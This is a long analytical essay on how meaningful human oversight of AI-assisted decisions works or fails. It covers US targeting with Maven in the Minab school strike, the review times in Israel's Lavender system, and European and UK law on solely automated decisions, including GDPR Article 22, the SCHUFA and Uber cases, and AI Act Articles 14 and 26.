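A target is *deliberate* if military staff chose it in advance, unlike, say, a vehicle that turns up during a battle. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describe how the United States normally handles such targets. Together, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

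1. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence and record what a site is. The official record sits in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry.
2. The regional command, which for Iran is US Central Command, keeps a list of possible targets that it has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list.
3. The command can ask for *target vetting*, a check on whether the intelligence behind an entry is accurate. This step is optional.
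4. When a campaign begins, planners rank the targets and match each one with a weapon and a unit.
5. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images in fine detail.
6. A commander decides whether to strike, and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

Palantir's Maven Smart System does much of its work at the fourth step. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It also proposes which unit should strike and with which weapons. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.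 From late 2024 it included Anthropic's language model Claude, which scanned and summarised documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from this work and recruited other companies.

People approve a target at several of these steps, so they are in the loop in the strict sense. But everyone after the first step starts from what the first analysts recorded. A lawyer who reads an entry carefully can notice that it contradicts itself or that the law protects such a site, but she can't learn that the building has changed unless somebody gives her newer images or she looks outside the file.

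According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on the list for years. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review what they receive.

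### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school shares a block with buildings that the Revolutionary Guard's navy uses. Just Security notes that those buildings were a lawful target.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe US forces were responsible for the strike on the school. It found no evidence that the school was in military use and concluded that it was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That conclusion rules out a missile that strayed from the naval buildings next door. The White House rejected the report. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) recounts that President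 Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was to blame. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had said in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. American responsibility is therefore well supported, although the government hasn't formally accepted it.

There is no final count of the dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and some later articles give at least 175. The two lowest counts include the most detail about who died, but in July the Associated Press still could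 not find a complete list of names.

The public knows much less about the approvals. Almost everything about them comes from unnamed officials describing a Pentagon inquiry whose findings were still unpublished in late November. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that preliminary findings put the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper's sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command. Two people confirmed to the *Washington Post* that the early findings pointed to an American strike (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These accounts agree, but they may not be fully independent, because some of the officials could have been describing the same document.

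### The analyst who noticed

In June Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, which matters for any idea of oversight based on attention. According to the version in the *Los Angeles Times*, which The Decoder summarises, American records classed the building as part of a naval facility, but it had become a school. The analyst flagged this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database.

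By this account, an analyst paid attention to the evidence, understood it and reached the right judgment seven years before the strike. But the analyst could only leave a note, and the pipeline didn't deliver it to anyone who could take the building off the list.

Attention activation is therefore too narrow a goal if it covers only the person who approves the target. The pipeline also has to get what one person notices to the person who decides, early enough to affect the decision. Slowing down the final reviewers wouldn't have fixed this failure to pass information on. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt the target. Their approval is therefore very weak evidence of how carefully they read the file.

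The military could test the link with a seeded case, by entering a fictional change of use in the analysts' tool and checking whether it appears in the file that a commander sees. Such a test would probably have failed for years. Bloomberg reported that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one. MARS, the automated system that is meant to replace MIDB, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

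The final reviewers could have found the school in other ways. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This matters because automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term, requires contrary evidence that a competent reviewer could have found with reasonable effort. The clearest case in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) is from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had marked the plane as a fighter jet, but other data available to the crew contradicted that label. In Minab, reviewers would have had to look outside the file for the contrary evidence.

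Whether that was a reasonable effort depends on when they could have done it. If a web search and a comparison of two satellite images take 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. The command would struggle to find those hours during a battle, but it had kept many of these sites on its list for years.

### The dispute over the cause

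Albergotti blames people, in particular the thousands who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to build target lists. The article's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare more images and read more public information than analysts can. They also said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list for a long time. Their account is plausible, but much of it describes how deliberate targets are normally handled, so it doesn't establish what happened in this case.

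Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets. American strikes on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021 killed at least 52 civilians in total. Crootof attributes both strikes to people who read ambiguous information as confirming what they expected. In one review of more than 2,000 incidents, misidentification accounted for half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to prevent such mistakes and hired about 166 people for the work. Crootof writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

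Some of the officials who spoke to Bloomberg put more of the blame on reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, citing people involved in the internal review, that the military's records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Klare had earlier reported, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, that the site went onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. In neither account did the software order the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

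These explanations conflict less than the headlines imply, because they concern different steps. The old label explains how a school got onto a target list. The missing specialists may explain why it stayed there. Bloomberg later reported that civilian-harm staff had not assessed the site before the strike, which supports Crootof on this point. Reliance on Maven could explain why nobody questioned the label in the last days before the war. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures even where it didn't create the faulty intelligence.

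The evidence for the old label is the strongest, because several news organisations reported it and the UN mission criticised the failure to update intelligence. The evidence that reliance on AI changed the outcome is weaker. An investigator would have to show that the same staff would have checked the building if Maven hadn't recommended it. People had reviewed the site several times before the war without correcting the record, which suggests they might well have missed the error again.

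The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's reporting that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets for the sake of "expediency". Those warnings were general, whereas the analyst's note was about one building. But a commander who knows that a target list is unreliable and has the option of vetting it can't blame a missing database link alone. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. If CNN's sources are right, the failure was partly a lack of intention to reduce risk, the fourth condition of Sterz and colleagues, which better software or more attentive analysts wouldn't have supplied.

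The UN mission also gave a different reason for the strike. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An old label on a building and a tip about a person each need their own check. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

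The people who approved later targets may have learned little from this. After a notable strike, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency normally review all available intelligence to work out what happened. CNN reported that military leaders had not ordered this review by early July. One of its sources said the review couldn't run alongside the independent inquiry. Others said Central Command had shared what its staff learned from interviews with only a few officers, even though commanders were still launching strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision.

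### Twenty seconds per person

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours.

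The officers said they mainly used the 20 seconds to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. This check can catch an error only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. If Lavender wrongly marked 100 people and five of them were women, a reviewer who did the check perfectly would catch five errors and miss 95. The check would not catch mistakes that sources described, in which the system marked a man who had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone.

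According to the account, intelligence staff also checked several hundred of the system's results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At that error rate, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, and checking a sample can't show which ones.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

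The two sides disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of the human review could both be partly true. A unit could require analysts to verify each target while its officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could settle much of this, but the military hasn't published them. The 20-second figure comes from unnamed sources describing their own and their colleagues' work, mainly on suspected junior militants, so it can't be taken as an average for all Israeli strikes.

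### Maven's early use in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's image-recognition models were introduced there, and finds no evidence that the models reduced it. The study tests one defence of AI in targeting, which is that it reduces civilian harm overall even if some strikes go badly wrong. Albergotti compares this to self-driving cars, which still have terrible accidents but fewer of them. The study is from Airwars, which records civilian casualties, in partnership with The Intercept. It builds on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that the models arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017.

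Finding no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm does not show that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret how many strikes relied on Maven, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes in the same months that didn't. A comparison of the periods before and after December 2017 also reflects everything else that changed. In March 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. If the military doubles its strikes and each one is as dangerous to civilians as before, total harm doubles regardless of the software. Even a rise in harm per strike could come from looser rules about whom to attack. The finding still puts the burden of proof on those who say the technology has already made strikes safer.

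Shabibi also describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

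The software drew the commander's attention to the vehicle, but at most it supplied evidence that a vehicle was there and moving, which would be true whether it carried militants or farm workers. Helping people notice more objects in a battle, without also giving them evidence about what those objects are, could therefore lead to more mistaken strikes.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

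The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop, though journalists and officials often describe it that way.

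The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive permits both kinds, but most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include certain defences against incoming missiles. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and interfaces that operators can readily understand.

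These requirements would do little about the failures in Minab. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if software finds possible targets, ranks them and shows them to an operator, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to engage. If a commander picks a building from Maven's list and fires a cruise missile at it, an operator has selected the target. The definition doesn't depend on whether the file described a naval base or a school, or on whether the commander spent 20 seconds or an afternoon reviewing it.

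The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function. It added that human judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, but can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. This flexibility is useful because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a rule requiring ten minutes of deliberation would keep them from responding in time. The argument is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for years, because there is time to deliberate.

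The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what information the approver must receive or how old it may be. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how often commanders catch a wrong target. Its tests cover weapons and their operation, but the analyst's note disappeared between two databases long before anyone chose a weapon. The target list failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it didn't change when the building's use did. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI.

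## What the law counts as human involvement

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague. The main terms in European law on civilian decisions, "solely", "meaningful" and "effectively", are just as vague, but courts and regulators have begun to apply them to real reviewers.

Under data protection law, a person's rights depend on whether a human took part in the decision, while the EU's AI Act is about whether a human was able to oversee the system. An officer at the benefits agency can pass the second test and fail the first. If her screen shows the payslip and her override button works, she is able to oversee the model. But if she then approves case 94 without reading it, she has hardly taken part in the decision to stop the warehouse worker's payment.

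### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, London's public-sector innovation office, points out that human review can therefore take a decision outside the rule if it happens beforehand, or be a safeguard that the rule requires if it happens afterwards.

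European regulators do not accept that a decision stops being "solely" automated because a person clicks "approve". In joint guidelines quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), they write that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they tell organisations how regulators will read the law.

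Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies to the agency if its officers' involvement is only token. The agency would then need a national law that authorises automated stops and protects recipients. If the officers examine the files, Article 22 doesn't apply. An officer who reads every file and a colleague who reads none would leave identical logs, even though only the colleague's decisions are solely automated.

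### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

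Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly. On their account, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, not just the bank clerk's formal authority.

The phrase "draws strongly" is hard to apply to the agency. Suppose two officers each approve 99 of 100 recommendations, and the model is right in those 99 cases. The first officer works out every recipient's income from the documents before she looks at the recommendation. The second approves unless something on the screen looks odd. If frequent agreement were enough to show strong reliance, the first officer's decisions would count as automated just because the model was accurate. It makes more sense to ask whether an officer would have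 decided differently if the model had recommended something else. The agency could find out by hiding the recommendation in some cases or planting a wrong one, but the ruling doesn't require either.

The ruling also concerned two organisations, neither of which accepted the duty to explain. The agency runs its own model and is responsible for both steps, so the court's worry about a gap applies less to it.

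### Uber with reviewers and without them

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to a process that included people. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. A lower court had sided with Uber in 2021, accepting that members of its risk team had investigated and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its staff had, and nobody had talked to the drivers in person before deciding.

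Uber therefore lost despite the second signature. Given this ruling, a court may also expect the benefits agency to produce evidence of how its officers reviewed cases. A log with five officers' names and 10,000 clicks wouldn't show what the officers knew about the model or what they looked at before they clicked.

Uber's much larger penalty came from an easier case. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings and permanently for persistently low ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*,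 the fine also covers a failure to inform drivers properly, and Uber has appealed. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports Uber's reply that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

Nobody had read the drivers' files, so the regulator didn't have to judge how carefully anyone had reviewed them. If Uber has since added reviewers, a future investigator will have to find out what they do, which is harder. A large fine for having no reviewer gives companies a strong reason to appoint one, but a much weaker reason to give that person enough time.

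The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The proposal would replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could have made it.

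### What the Dutch regulator asks

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its tool in March 2025 as a consultation draft. It is for people who design human review and people who carry it out, whom it calls "assessors". The questions cover the reviewers themselves, the technology, the work process and the organisation's management. Six of them apply directly to the agency:

| What the regulator asks | The agency's answer |
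|---|---|
| Do reviewers have information that the algorithm lacks? | Yes. The payslip shows that the money was back pay |
| Could they decide without the algorithm? | The officers who once assessed claims from scratch could, but newer colleagues might struggle |
| How many cases do they assess a day? | 100, at 3.6 minutes each |
| Do they suffer for going against the algorithm? | Each override requires a written report, and the manager ranks officers by cases closed |
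| Do all the cases they see come from the algorithm? | Yes, and only the recommendations to stop a payment |
| How often do they go against it? | 12 times in last month's 10,000 cases |

The regulator says that this is not a checklist and that the assessment depends on the circumstances of each process. It sets no minimum review time or override rate. An agency with these answers would still have trouble defending its review, mainly because the workload and the reports push officers towards approval.

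Several of the regulator's examples show that formal authority to correct a system can have little practical effect. In one, a manager receives an alert from monitoring software that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert is about the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In another, about the Polish job centres, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

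The Dutch authority also wants organisations to test their review. It suggests counting overrides as a starting point for further investigation, and regularly using seeded cases, which it calls "mystery shopping". It also says reviewers should be able to justify accepting an outcome as well as rejecting one. Officers at the agency explain only their overrides, so this would close that gap.

Training can be a legal requirement too. The regulator cites a 2023 Austrian court decision requiring an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

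### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The matching rule for police and other law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words.

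Article 22B keeps a general restriction on solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as health data. For most other significant decisions, organisations may now make them without a human reviewer if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the outcome. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removes an existing right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

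In the UK, the agency might therefore be able to do without its five officers for files that contain only wages and bank records. A file that reveals a recipient's illness would fall under the stricter rule.

Under the new rules, the warehouse worker gets the four safeguards in Article 22C only if no officer was meaningfully involved in his case. An agency that wrongly treats its officers' clicks as meaningful involvement will therefore withhold those safeguards from the very people whose files nobody read. Benefits law would still give the worker some protection. Counsel's *Good decision making* notes that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision that carries a right of appeal.

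In its draft guidance on the new rules, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, but in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

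The ICO already thinks many organisations misjudge the test. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of the employers had described their tools as mere decision support. Thirty employers can't show how common the mistake is, but it is easy to see how it happens. If software rejects 150 of 180 applicants and a manager carefully reads only the other 30 applications, no human took part in the 150 rejections.

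At the benefits agency, too, no officer ever sees the file of the woman whose employer cut her hours. If leaving her payment unchanged counts as a decision, that decision is fully automated, however carefully the officers read everyone else's files.

### The duty to inquire

If a UK agency's officers are meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22C does not apply, but the agency must still obey general public law. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that officials who rely on an AI recommendation have a duty to find out whether it is fit to rely on.

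The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with the comprehensives. Lord Diplock, one of the judges who ruled against the minister, said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister hadn't found out whether the council could make a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

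Later cases made it hard to challenge a decision on this ground. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible.

Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed depends on the legal context and on how heavily the official relies on the system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual standard is strict enough and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because a system's reliability becomes central information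 once an authority relies substantially on the system. Judges could adopt Huq's approach without inventing a new test, but claimants would still have to meet the existing standard, and courts would still uphold a lot of mediocre oversight.

The warehouse worker's chances would depend on what the agency knew. Across all files, the model is wrong in 1 of every 100 recommendations, and a court might find it reasonable to rely on such a system after proper testing. But in the earlier example, the model was wrong in 60 of the 150 files with lump sums, or 40%. If the agency knew this and still stopped payments without checking what the lump sums were for, it would struggle to argue that any reasonable authority would have been satisfied. If the agency had never measured the error rate, the worker could argue that it lacked information it needed.

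The duty concerns what the authority found out, so an authority can breach it even if its officers pay close attention. An officer might study every page on her screen and still not know how often the model errs, because nobody at the authority has checked.

### Article 14 and the duties around it

The AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It assigns separate duties to the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. If the agency built its own model, it would be both. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so the agency's model would normally be covered.

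Article 14 makes providers responsible for designing high-risk systems that allow effective oversight. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
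- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

At the agency, the first item would require the provider to tell officers about the problem with lump sums if the provider knows of it. The fourth requires a working override, so payment software that ignored the officer's entry would fail. But every item is about what the officer is enabled to do. An officer who reads her files and a colleague who reads nothing use the same screen, so whether the screen meets Article 14 doesn't depend on which of them is using it.

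Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority they need, and to give them the "necessary support". The Act sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator who thinks 3.6 minutes is too little would have to argue that this support includes adequate time. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for not specifying how long oversight should last or how organisations should arrange it. Some deployers, including public authorities, must also describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights (Article 27).

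High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months can be too short, as the outside reviewer who found Nick van Terheyden's blood test justified read his records seven months after the test. The logs may also lack what an inspector needs most, because the agency's system could record every input and recommendation, as the Act intends, without recording whether anybody opened the payslip. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises companies that buy AI systems to ask whether they will be able to reconstruct how a decision was reached and whether the system stores the reasons for overrides.

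The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses. The log must show who verified the match, but it doesn't have to show how they checked it.

Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), written in November 2026, gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must comply. The original Act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already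 used comply, so an agency with an old model might have longer.

### Awareness of a bias whose causes lie elsewhere

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first cognitive bias named in any EU law. The phrase was already in the Commission's first draft, from April 2021. The European Parliament had earlier referred to experiments on people who trust machines over their own judgment, but the final Act explains little about why it names this bias and not others.

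Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two parties that should have it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias. But research attributes the bias to many causes, and the provider controls only some of them, such as the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training, working conditions and what happens to people who make mistakes, yet Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have a duty to address the bias where they control its causes, because the "competence" and "support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. This reading is plausible, but a court might not adopt it.

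They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty just by giving notice. The agency's supplier could add a line to the screen that says "People tend to over-rely on automated recommendations." The officers would then know about the bias, but they would still have 100 cases a day and a report to write for every override. The experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that a warning would offset those pressures.

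A provider worried about being blamed for automation bias could overcorrect by making the system flag every output as uncertain, so that officers reject more of them. The agency would then have to deal with the resulting errors. In the earlier calculation, officers who rejected 10% of sound recommendations created 990 errors while correcting 80. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias may reflect a preference for human mistakes over machine ones. That preference may make sense where a wrongful stop does far more harm than a wrongful payment, but not for every system.

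To fix this, they would use *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias, and should bind both providers and deployers. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would give the best evidence, but they doubt that legislators would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. A checklist written by psychologists would be cheaper. However, researchers still disagree about basic matters, including whether reviewers with only one task are at risk, so if the standards refer to current research, both sides in a dispute could find an expert to support them.

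Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have met all the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. For example, the agency may have trained the colleague who reads nothing, warned her and given her a good screen, but she still contributes only a click to the decision.

### Who has to prove what

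The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for showing that it complies. In principle, the agency must therefore show that its officers were meaningfully involved, and the warehouse worker doesn't have to prove that nobody read his file. Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because it couldn't show meaningful involvement by its staff. In practice, the worker first needs a reason to suspect that the review was nominal, and the letter he receives is unlikely to give him one. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

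| Rule | Who has to show what | What the evidence is mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The agency: that human involvement was more than a token | The reviewers' authority, knowledge, information and workload |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | The agency: that involvement was meaningful | The same, plus how far profiling produced the decision |
| *Tameside* duty | The claimant: that no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the inquiries made | What the authority knew about the case and, if Huq is right, about the system |
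| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider: that the system can be overseen effectively. The deployer: that it assigned suitable people and supported them | Design, documents, training and logs |

A breach of the AI Act's oversight duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but an authority would have trouble proving that an overseer lacked awareness, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument a provider could make that it only had to make awareness possible, since Article 14 demands *effective* oversight. They suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider failed. But a provider can only reduce the bias, not promise to eliminate it, since even well-trained people sometimes follow bad advice, so not every instance can be evidence of failure.

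A single wrong approval would seldom prove bias, because the officer may have misread the payslip or may have made the same mistake without the model. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and look for suspicious timestamps. Sometimes it isn't clear which decisions were wrong. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring system counts it as fair if it selects women at a rate of at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind it to the provider's threshold. A reviewer who accepted the list might have been biased, or might have had a different and defensible view of fairness.

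None of the rules in the table expressly requires a record that a reviewer examined the evidence in a particular case. Article 22 comes closest in its wording because it applies to each decision separately, but regulators and courts mostly judge the overall review process and infer from it how an individual's case was handled. This inference works well when reviewers had no realistic chance to examine the evidence, as at 1.2 seconds per claim, but badly when they could have read the file and may have done so.

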